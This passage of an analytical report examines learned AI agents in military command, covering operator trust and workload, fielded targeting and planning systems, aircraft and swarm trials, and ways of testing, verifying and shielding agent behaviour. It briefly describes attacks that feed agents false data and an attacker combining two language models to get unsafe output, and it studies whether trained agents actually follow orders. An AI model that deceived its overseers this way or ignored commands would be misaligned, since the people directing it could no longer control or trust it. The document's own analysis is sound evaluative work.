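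Language models could turn all this into fluent prose, but Mirsky and colleagues report that a fluent rationale can increase acceptance without identifying the real basis of a recommendation. They also report that explanations do not consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI. In DASH 2, the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made the battle managers more confident. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the reasons helped the managers reject invalid recommendations or only made them more willing to accept any recommendation.

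### Trust and workload

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a tool about as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies, so more trust is not always better. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. An officer who accepts everything approves all 30 bad ones along with the 70 good ones. An officer who checks them, catching two-thirds of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting a tenth of the good ones, approves 63 good and 10 bad.

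If the tool improves to 97%, the same checking rejects almost ten good recommendations to catch two bad ones. That could be a waste of time when choosing a refuelling route but worthwhile when a mistake would mean a strike on a hospital. Disuse also does harm. If DASH 3's figures held in ordinary conditions, a staff that refused to use the best tool would produce invalid plans about half the time, whereas with the tool nearly all its plans would be valid.

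The officers' task is harder because reliability changes. A policy that used to be reliable may fail under jamming, and its output may look just as confident. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether people delegate, verify and intervene at the right times, instead of asking whether they approve of the tool. The DASH accounts report that trust grew during the events, but not how often operators accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones, so the growing trust may have been either justified or an early stage of automation bias. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Making them comfortable would be the wrong goal if the training did not also teach them when to refuse.

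Claims about operators' workload go further than the evidence. Researchers measured workload in DASH 2, but the official account gives no figures. After a later event, an Air Force scientist said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Henley reports this in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, also without figures. Neither event tested how many agents one person can supervise.

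Simple arithmetic suggests why that number matters. Suppose each drone needs a decision every three minutes on average, at random times, and each decision takes 20 seconds. Nine drones would fill all of the supervisor's time. With six, a request waits about 20 seconds on average. With eight, it waits about 80 seconds, and the decision takes another 20. If a threat is 90 seconds away, the supervisor of eight drones decides too late about four times in ten, despite being idle for a ninth of the time.

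One proposed remedy is to adjust the agents' authority automatically. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate this with equations and no participants. In their model, authority changes at the rate

0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

where T is trust, S is shared awareness of the situation and σ is uncertainty. Authority is meant to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But with the starting values of 0.40 for trust and 0.25 for shared awareness, it would still rise slightly even if uncertainty reached 1. The equation for mental workload has a similar problem. As printed, the person's load falls fastest when the person does all the work by hand. The model is more useful as a list of things that affect one another than as a prediction.

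Its simulated mission does point to a plausible danger, that a human supervisor could suddenly have to take back the software's work. This happened in the simulation because trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the software's authority in steps. If eight drones lost their authority at the same moment and each needed a 20-second decision from the supervisor, the last would wait 140 seconds for its turn.

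## Field trials and systems in service

Military headquarters already use AI, and the United States relied on it in its 2026 war with Iran. Governments have disclosed almost nothing to suggest that this AI includes multi-agent reinforcement learning. The command systems in service combine shared data, computer vision, language models and conventional software. Learned policies have flown real fighter jets, but only in trials and usually one jet at a time.

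In the experiments described so far, an "agent" is usually a policy trained with a reward, but in Pentagon announcements the word usually means a program built around a language model to carry out tasks for a user. Several such programs can work together without anyone having trained them together or given them a reward for the mission.

### Command systems on trial and in service

| System | What it does | Who decides | Publicly known methods |
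|---|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 | Links existing systems and data, including allies' | Commanders who use the linked systems | Vary by project |
| Next Generation C2 | Gives Army units shared data and applications | Commanders and their staffs | Conventional software and unspecified machine learning |
| Maven Smart System | Finds possible targets, ranks weapons for them, passes on orders | Operators check targets and order strikes | Computer vision, language models, a ranking algorithm of undisclosed type |
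| Thunderforge | Supports planning and wargames | Planners and commanders | Language models and simulation |
| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and presents target options | Commanders | Software agents, apparently built on language models |
| Pacific special operations pilot | Puts computing and AI tools close to troops | Commanders divide tasks between people and agents | Small models of unspecified type |

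None of these systems is publicly described as containing a policy trained by MARL. A ranking or simulation component could include one, since public sources give little detail about methods. But companies like to advertise such features, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the systems don't have one.

CJADC2 is the broadest and least specific entry. Its first working version combined "some existing software applications and data feeds", according to *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024), so it probably has no single algorithm.

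Maven is the military AI system that commanders use most visibly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo made it a programme with stable funding in March 2026, when every regional command already used it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video, and an analyst checks the label. The user then compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target by time, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen.

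A weighted score could rank weapons by time, distance and fuel without any learning. Language models came later, to answer questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled that role until a dispute in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its own vendors to remove Claude. Palantir, which builds Maven, says its software can run on other companies' models. Swapping the model may be easy to engineer, but a different model could suggest different options from the same data, so the Pentagon would have to repeat any tests on the new model's advice.

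### The Army's new network in the desert

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for its separate artillery, logistics and airspace systems. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: radios and satellite links, computing hardware, shared data, and the applications that soldiers see. In a May 2026 exercise, algorithms sorted the information from soldiers' devices and sent it to the artillery's map and software. A fire support officer then sent the mission to the guns, according to the US Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. A sister division has practised digital calls for fire with an "AI mission system", which the US Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* does not describe further.

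The largest test came in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers used the prototype for ten days in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that troops liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. However, hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and applications left out data the troops needed. Some soldiers got their antennas working again by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. None of the research simulators modelled that kind of failure, but a learned policy on the same network would also have lost its messages.

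The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. The Army's own account, *Army leaders* (2026), says the system shortens the path from finding a target to hitting it, but gives no times, error rates or comparison with the old systems. Published evidence on jamming is also limited. According to GAO, Army evaluators judged the communications resilient after a test in early 2026 but said the test had not fully stressed them. The Washington Times (2026) reported before the May exercise that the Army planned to include electronic warfare, cyberattacks and a live opponent.

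Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that an Army memo of September 2025 found critical security deficiencies in the first prototype, and that the Army says it has since mitigated them. The false-data experiments on TigerClaw agents assumed an attacker who could alter what an agent receives. Because a shared data layer gives every application the same data, one successful intrusion could mislead many applications at once.

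The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found no detailed schedule or lifetime cost estimate behind that goal. The Pentagon replied that the Army had since produced a unit-by-unit schedule and was validating a cost estimate (DefenseScoop, *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*). The next recipient is I Corps, which commands troops across the Pacific. Its commander wants the system throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that this depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

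Learning agents have only a faint connection to all this. AGAMOTTO, the prototype whose simulated squad never fought, was built with NGC2 in mind. The Army Research Laboratory, which trained the TigerClaw agents, has perhaps the best-documented record in reinforcement learning for command, but it took a language model to the July exercise, its generative planner COA-GPT. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

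An older approach, which searches for good moves on both sides without learning from practice battles, may also be coming back. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army gave nine companies a combined $93.6 million in October 2026 to write NGC2 applications. One of them, Stilman Advanced Strategies, is known for a game-solving method of this kind, but the announcement doesn't specify which method the company's application will use.

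### Planning agents and target options

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's main attempt to put AI into high-level planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave the work to Scale AI in March 2025, with Microsoft supplying language models and Anduril providing the modelling. The users are the American headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. They want help designing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

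The official description of Thunderforge, quoted by Defense One (2025), mentions language models, AI-driven simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming". beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes a design in which each agent acts as a digital staff officer, and the agents combine their analyses and run official simulations. Learned policies could control the units in those simulations, but so could hand-written rules, which most agent-based models use. Pacific headquarters planned to try the tools in June 2025 in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

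In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, Scale AI says its agents cut planning time by 36%. The test seems to have covered only mission analysis, an early step in planning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the company's promotion, an unnamed research organisation found that planning teams finished this step 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The use of control groups makes this better evidence than most in the field. But if mission analysis takes three hours out of twelve, cutting it by 36% saves about 65 minutes, or 9% of the total. The number of teams tested also matters a lot, since planning teams vary.

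Agent Network deals more directly with targets. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It adds that the software does not autonomously select or strike targets. That describes who gives final approval, but an agent still does some of the selecting when it shows a commander three possible targets and leaves out a fourth.

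Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports an objection by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it must fail on tasks that need more. The argument is correct for a model that answers in one short pass, but weaker for an agent, which can write out long intermediate work or hand a calculation to a conventional program. A Pentagon intelligence security official raises a more practical worry in the same article, calling it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs.

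The Pacific pilot deals with slow or lost connections to big data centres. Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of the special operations headquarters for the Pacific, began by taking away people's computers and making them write their tasks on whiteboards. He then gave back only the tools each task needed. Selvam worked with Amazon's cloud business to plan small computing nodes that could support a battalion. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes how commanders would divide the work, for example by giving six out of ten tasks to people and four to agents.

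Selvam presents the problem partly as one of saving milliseconds, because data may have to travel 9,000 miles. But the distance alone adds only about 70 milliseconds each way in a fibre cable, which no staff would notice. A stronger reason to run small models near the troops is that an enemy can cut or jam the link. This makes them worth using even if they are somewhat worse than large ones, and the same would apply to small learned policies if anyone wanted to field them.

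The Air Force's plans for wargames come closest to the MARL literature. In 2025 it asked industry for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game and play against one another, against people or alongside them. A senior official said in November 2026 that the service definitely plans to use the tools for both sides (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The official also hopes to build "personas" of commanders, which sound more like language models than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

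### Learned policies in real aircraft

Trials have gone further in aviation. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it with two pilots aboard. DARPA used it to continue the work of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a learned agent had beaten a pilot in simulation. AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed nose to nose within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

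DARPA reported that the pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The trial therefore shows that a learned policy can, under supervision, fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without breaking the safety rules badly enough for a pilot to step in. DARPA did not say who won, so the trial is not evidence that the policy fights better than a pilot. There were also only 21 flights. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, a failure rate as high as 13% per flight would still be statistically plausible.

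Sweden's Saab and the German company Helsing flew a similar test in 2025. Helsing's Centaur, which the company trains with reinforcement learning, took control of a Gripen E in three flights, the last against a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred for long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The test again involved one learned policy in one aircraft, with a person on board.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to extend the work to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Teamwork begins to matter there because one aircraft can use its radar while another keeps its own off and shoots. The obvious application is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. RTX and Shield AI supply their mission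 software. Shield AI also worked on the X-62A, but the companies have not said publicly whether any policy on the new jets learned its tactics with teammates.

### What gets lost between simulator and vehicle

A policy usually performs worse in the real world than in the simulator where it was trained. This sim-to-real gap comes partly from physics, since a simulator may get drag slightly wrong or assume that a control surface moves the moment the policy commands it. When two jets close at 1,200 miles per hour, an unmodelled delay of a tenth of a second leaves them 54 metres closer than in the simulation. Real sensor data is also affected by glare, vibration and gaps. DARPA's programme manager said that the first X-62A flights had shown some differences from the simulations, though no major problems. Across the 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

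The standard remedy is to randomise the simulator. At the start of each episode, the designers might draw the drag from between 80% and 120% of their best estimate and the control delay from between 20 and 100 milliseconds. They train the policy to do well on average across all these versions of the aircraft and hope that the real one falls within the range. A policy with memory can do better still, because it can infer a long delay from a sluggish response to its first few commands. If the real delay is 150 milliseconds, though, the policy has not trained on it. Designers can widen the range, but this makes the policy cautious everywhere, as already described for robust training.

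Developers can also use real flights to correct the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, a racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They measured how the drone's real movements and camera readings differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift also had a weakness that better simulated aerodynamics would not have fixed. It did not track whether it was ahead or behind, so it always flew for the fastest expected time, even when a safer line would have won.

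The gap between simulation and reality has more sources when several vehicles operate together, because each vehicle's errors affect the others. Batra and colleagues' *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is one of the clearer demonstrations of MARL on real machines. In simulation, the drones flew in tight formation, avoided moving obstacles and chased evaders together. The real drones were palm-sized, with very little computing power, and they held position and swapped places. The policies transferred without further training, which was an achievement, but only for the simpler behaviours they had learned.

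Large groups are also likely to lose members during a mission, even when each one is reliable. If each drone has a 99% chance of working throughout, a swarm of 100 has only a 37% chance of losing none. A swarm's policy therefore has to work when teammates are missing, whereas many of the simulated teams had a fixed membership.

### Swarms outdoors

DARPA's OFFSET programme (2017–2021) aimed to let a small unit use up to 250 aerial and ground robots in a city. Raytheon said that one operator controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones in the programme's last field experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The operator chose from a set of tactics, such as surrounding a building, and the software assigned robots to each instead of the operator steering them individually. Engineers had written the tactics beforehand, so OFFSET provides evidence about how to direct a swarm but little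 about whether robots can learn swarm tactics through MARL.

Researchers at Oregon State University measured the operators' workload during the experiment. It often exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the operators still completed their missions. This is consistent with the calculation about supervising eight drones. One person can direct 130 robots if each order covers a whole group, but not if each robot needs separate decisions.

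| Trial | Real vehicles | People | How the behaviour came about | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, 2021 | 130, plus 30 simulated | One operator | Engineers wrote the tactics | Missions completed, with short periods of overload |
| Quadrotor study, 2021 | A small group | Researchers | MARL in simulation | Held position and swapped places |
| X-62A, 2023 | One, against a crewed F-16 | Safety pilots on board | Reinforcement learning | No safety takeovers in dogfights; winner undisclosed |
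| Swift, 2023 | One, against one human-controlled drone | Nobody controlling Swift | Reinforcement learning and real flight data | 15 wins, 10 losses |
| Gripen E, 2025 | One; one flight against a Gripen D | Pilot on board | Reinforcement learning | Three flights; win rate undisclosed |

The successes in the table involve either many vehicles with hand-written tactics or very few vehicles with learned behaviour. No published military trial clearly combines large numbers with learned behaviour. The Pentagon still wants many more autonomous vehicles. In September 2026 it proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance robotic forces across the services from late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A memo two months later set near-term deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines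 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Iran and Ukraine

The most quoted figure about AI in the Iran war is that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes depends on the whole campaign, including how many aircraft and missiles were within range and how long planners had been preparing target lists. In 2003, before Maven existed, the United States fired hundreds of cruise missiles at Iraq in a single day. The tenfold figure may describe a real gain in how fast a targeting staff can process targets, rather than in how many strikes are possible.

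CSIS also cites American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war in several ways, but even a tenth of that gain would change how headquarters work. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures all measure speed, staffing or volume rather than accuracy. To support the conclusion, someone would have to count how many of the 1,000 targets were what the operators thought they were, and compare that with strikes planned the old way.

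At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes have distracted attention from how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed. One thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. If 50 people checked them in parallel, each target could have 72 minutes of one person's time, which might be plenty. With five people, it would be about seven minutes. We could therefore judge human control better from the number of checkers, and how much of the work they had finished before the war, than from the number of targets.

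Other claims from the war are even harder to assess. The head of Air Force special operations said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). That may be true, but checking it would require an estimate of how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff working beside operators at Transportation Command prototyped dozens of applications during the campaign. This is evidence of demand and quick work, but it doesn't show how much cargo arrived sooner.

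The most common use of AI at the front in Ukraine is to guide attack drones over the final stretch to a target. A person flies the drone towards the target and selects it, then computer vision takes over where jamming often breaks the radio link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation had raised hit rates from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are field estimates, and crews may save the better drones for easier days, but a large effect is plausible because the drone can keep steering after it loses the link. The software guides one drone for a few seconds, so these results are not evidence about coordination between drones.

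Ukrainian units have used small drone swarms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one drone to scout and two to drop bombs. People set the target area and approved the attack, while the drones worked out the route and timing among themselves. The company has not published enough to show whether any of this coordination was learned. The clearest evidence of a benefit is the saving in labour, since an operation took three people instead of nine. The reports do not compare hits or losses with those of three drones flown separately.

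### What is known about China

The Pentagon describes China's Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as a counterpart or answer to CJADC2. According to Demarest's summary of the American assessment, the concept links sensors, communications and command so that the Chinese armed forces can quickly find weaknesses and direct fire at them. This is a rival's account of a concept, and it doesn't establish which parts work. Outside analysts mostly have to piece the rest together from journal articles, patents, purchasing notices, arms fairs and state television.

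Some Chinese research closely resembles American work. In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a paper by Chinese aerodynamics researchers who had tested a reinforcement learning policy in a small uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft beat another drone, flown by a person on the ground, in about 90 seconds. If the paper is accurate, China tested such a policy in a real dogfight before the United States did so with the X-62A, although China used much smaller aircraft and the human pilot could not feel the manoeuvres. A single reported win is not enough to estimate how often the policy would lose.

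Claims about swarms are larger and vaguer. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. As with OFFSET, the figure means little unless we know what the soldier decided, how many drones dropped out and whether anyone jammed them. Launching 200 drones on fixed routes is much easier than getting them to adapt to one another.

Chinese researchers are also using language models for planning. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a group at Xi'an Technological University had used a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the researchers said would have taken human planners 48 hours. That is about 17 seconds per scenario, far too little time to read one properly, so the comparison can't describe real staff work. The system presumably scored simple variations, and its value would depend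 on how good the scores were.

Open sources can overstate or understate progress. Universities and arms companies have reasons to exaggerate, and a patent or purchasing notice may never lead to a working system. The most capable programmes are also the least likely to appear in a journal. The same is true of the United States, though American auditors and reporters can sometimes publish what went wrong in desert trials.

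## What testing and built-in limits can guarantee

The 21 flights of the X-62A were too few to show how rarely a learned policy fails. Evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from simulated battles, which are easy to repeat, and from proofs and limits that designers build into the software.

### What a win rate establishes

The British agents playing Red won 182 of 200 test campaigns, or 91%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation between repeats of the test, runs from about 86% to 94%. With 2,000 campaigns at the same win rate, it would narrow to about 90% to 92%.

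Rare failures take far more trials. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

and n trials without a failure therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. To show that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 missions, testers need about 30,000 clean missions. A single failure among them raises the number to about 47,000. At the speed of the British air simulator, 30,000 campaigns would take a little over a day. At one real flight a day, they would take 82 years.

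Both calculations assume independent trials. If a team fights 200 battles, 20 on each of ten laydowns, and the laydown mostly decides who wins, the team has taken closer to ten tests than 200. Even if it won all 200, a failure rate of up to 26% on new laydowns would remain plausible.

The results also hold only for the kinds of scenario the testers sampled. A policy that loses every battle on 2% of laydowns and wins all the others would score about 98% in random testing, and 150 random battles would have about a one in 20 chance of missing the weakness. An enemy who finds the weakness, as the trained attackers did with superhuman Go programs, can win every time.

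### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Testing each agent separately can miss failures that occur only when agents interact. Suppose two drones guard a headquarters at night, and at least one must always watch the road. The designers train each drone with a partner that never leaves its post, so each learns to land and recharge whenever its partner is in the air. Both drones pass every test, but on their first night together, each detects the other in the air and both land, leaving the road unwatched.

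Theorists have proved that agents that are safe individually are not always safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal example with three capabilities, in which two agents can reach a forbidden result together but neither can reach it alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs agents that are safe alone on every input but unsafe when paired with a matching agent. Such an agent could pass tests with many partners and fail with the next one. These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

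*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two language models 43% of the time, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure doesn't apply to a team that a headquarters assembled carefully. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent could degrade the group's results. Allied headquarters with their own planning agents might have the same problem.

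*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system in the configuration its owners will deploy, over many rounds, because failures need time to develop and spread. The work grows quickly with the number of possible teams. Ten types of agent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and running 30,000 clean trials for each pair would take 1.35 million trials before testing any larger group. A force can save effort by testing only the teams it intends to field, but combat losses will create teams it hasn't tested.

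### Proofs about neural policies

Formal verification checks every input in a chosen range instead of a sample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the most mature version, which checks one decision at a time. Designers specify a range of inputs, such as all possible sensor readings near a border, and the outputs that would be unsafe. A program then looks for an input in that range that produces an unsafe output, or proves that there is none.

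A tiny network shows how this works. Let x be a drone's distance from a border, which sensor error leaves anywhere between 1 and 3 kilometres. The drone turns back if y is above zero, where

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, but they rise together, so their difference, y, is always 1. A program that bounds the terms separately finds only that y lies between −1 and 3, which is too wide to prove anything useful. Splitting the range into four half-kilometre pieces solves the problem by narrowing the bounds on y to 0.5 and 1.5 in each piece. But a policy with ten inputs, each cut into four, would have about a million pieces.

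The annual competition for these programs gives an idea of the sizes researchers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmarks used in the first four rows below. Teams could attempt these problems but did not necessarily solve every case.

| Problem | Size of network | What the check covers |
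|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | One decision |
| Image recognition | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | One label, with small changes to the pixels |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Behaviour over time |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 parameters | Behaviour over time |
| Two agents pushing a box | 32 memory units, 20 by 20 grid | Sampled estimate for each agent |

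Networks with millions of parameters appear only in problems about a single output. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be safe by that standard at each step and still crash because small errors add up. Proofs about whole missions also need a model of how the world responds, and they require more computation as the mission gets longer. Verification programs can also be wrong, so the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

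The last row comes from Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies have memory, which makes them harder to check. An exact method ran out of time at 45 minutes on a single agent with 12 memory units. They instead trained a second network to recognise which memories could occur, sampled from those and counted the bad actions. For the larger box-pushing task, they estimated that 1.73% of possible histories lead to a bad action, with an error of up to 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 4%. Some of the possible histories may hardly ever happen in a mission.

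For a sampled estimate within ε of the true rate, with a chance δ of being further off, the number of samples has to be at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of error of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires about 184 million samples. Marzari and Marchesini's program processed a million in under a twentieth of a second, so computing time isn't the main obstacle. The second network misjudged up to 0.8% of memories in the largest test, and sampling more actions doesn't reduce that error.

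Safety is also harder to define for teams. Both works count a team as safe if every agent keeps to its own rule. The two night-watch drones would pass with the rule "land only if the other is in the air", even though both could land at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking agents one by one is enough. Verifiers built for single networks also don't scale to teams that exchange messages. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) addresses this by copying the policies into decision trees, which are easier to check. The proof applies to the trees, so the designers must either field the trees or measure how far they differ from the networks.

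### Shields

A shield is a separate program that blocks forbidden actions while the agent is operating. It has to act while the agent can still avoid the violation. For example, a drone moving three cells per step that can slow by only one cell per step travels three more cells before it stops, two in the next step and one in the step after. If the border is two cells away, the drone can't stop in time, so a shield that blocks only the move across the border acts too late.

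To find the point of no return, the designers start with the set of all states that break no rule. They remove each state that has no action certain to keep the drone inside the set, and repeat this until no more states can be removed. The shield allows only actions that keep the drone in the remaining states, and the learned policy selects among them. Building the shield is easier than proving that the network always selects good actions, because the shield works whatever the network's output.

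With teams, shields can be too strict. If each night-watch drone may take only actions that are safe whatever its partner does, neither is ever allowed to land. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) solve this by having each drone's shield guarantee behavior that the other shields can rely on. If one drone's shield makes it keep watch, the other's can let it land. A program checks all the guarantees together before the mission, so the drones don't need to coordinate during it to stay safe. In the tests where simpler separate shields were possible, this method earned more reward than those shields did, approaching that of a central controller with a shield.

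The guarantee depends on the model used to check it. If the model includes the possibility that the enemy shoots down a drone, the check will reject a guarantee that this drone will watch the road, and the force may need a third drone. The model must also have a finite number of states. Eight drones on a 100 by 100 grid have 10³² joint positions, so the designers have to simplify the model. Marzari and colleagues report that demonstrations so far have mostly used small, discrete problems.

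Most shields also require designers to know how actions affect safety, a requirement that *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "seldom met in practice". Its shield instead uses ranges of probabilities estimated from samples. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield designed for the worst an adversary could do let an agent reach its goal without being caught. This approach helps against an enemy who chooses the scenario, as long as the model includes the enemy's moves.

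Shields work well for rules that software can check from reliable data, such as borders, minimum distances and weapon locks. They are much weaker for a rule such as "never attack an ambulance", because if the sensors label an ambulance as a missile launcher, the shield will let the attack through.

### Training with a limit

Designers can also put a limit into the training itself. Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward r and a separate cost c at each step, and looks for the policy that

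maximises E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many missions and d is the most cost that the commander will accept. The usual method subtracts λ times the excess cost from the reward. Training raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This could help with the TigerClaw agents, whose designers found it hard to choose a fixed penalty for losses. A commander can more easily say "lose no more than two units" than decide how many points a unit is worth.

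But the limit applies to the average loss. With γ close to 1, an agent that loses nothing in seven battles and all 16 of its units in the eighth has an average loss of two and meets the limit. The average also covers only the battles in training. A shield is better for preventing something that must never happen, provided that the designers can model it.

### Whether an agent obeys

The same method can train agents to follow orders. Dutch aerospace and military researchers tried this in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and fight (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*). They trained one network to control all of a side's units according to commands that another program chose from a set of 16. The goal was to win while carrying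 out each command successfully at least 80% of the time.

By that measure the agent was obedient, with success rates between 75% and 100%. The researchers then froze the network, stopped games at a suitable point and compared what happened under different commands.

| Command | Success rate in training | Behaviour measured | Under a reference command | Under this command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
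| Build heavy units | 75% | Heavy share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Build ranged units | 80% | Ranged share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Go on the offensive | 79% | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy's (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | 79% | Workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The last two commands had no measurable effect. The agent received the order to attack only once it had an army, and in some of those situations the army advanced just as far under any other order. Because a success rate doesn't show whether the agent followed an order or would have acted the same way anyway, Leenders and colleagues recommend comparing its behavior under different orders in the same situation. Anyone testing a military agent could do the same in a simulator.

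The agent also played well. Against the two strongest opponents that it had not met in training, its win rates were 97% and 34%, compared with 55% and 1% for an ordinary PPO agent. A fixed set of commands did about as well, so the gain didn't come from choosing commands to suit the opponent. But obeying an order could also make the agent lose. Against one opponent, an order to build heavy instead of light units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. An agent that ignored the order would have won, but it would have taken the decision away from whoever gave the order.

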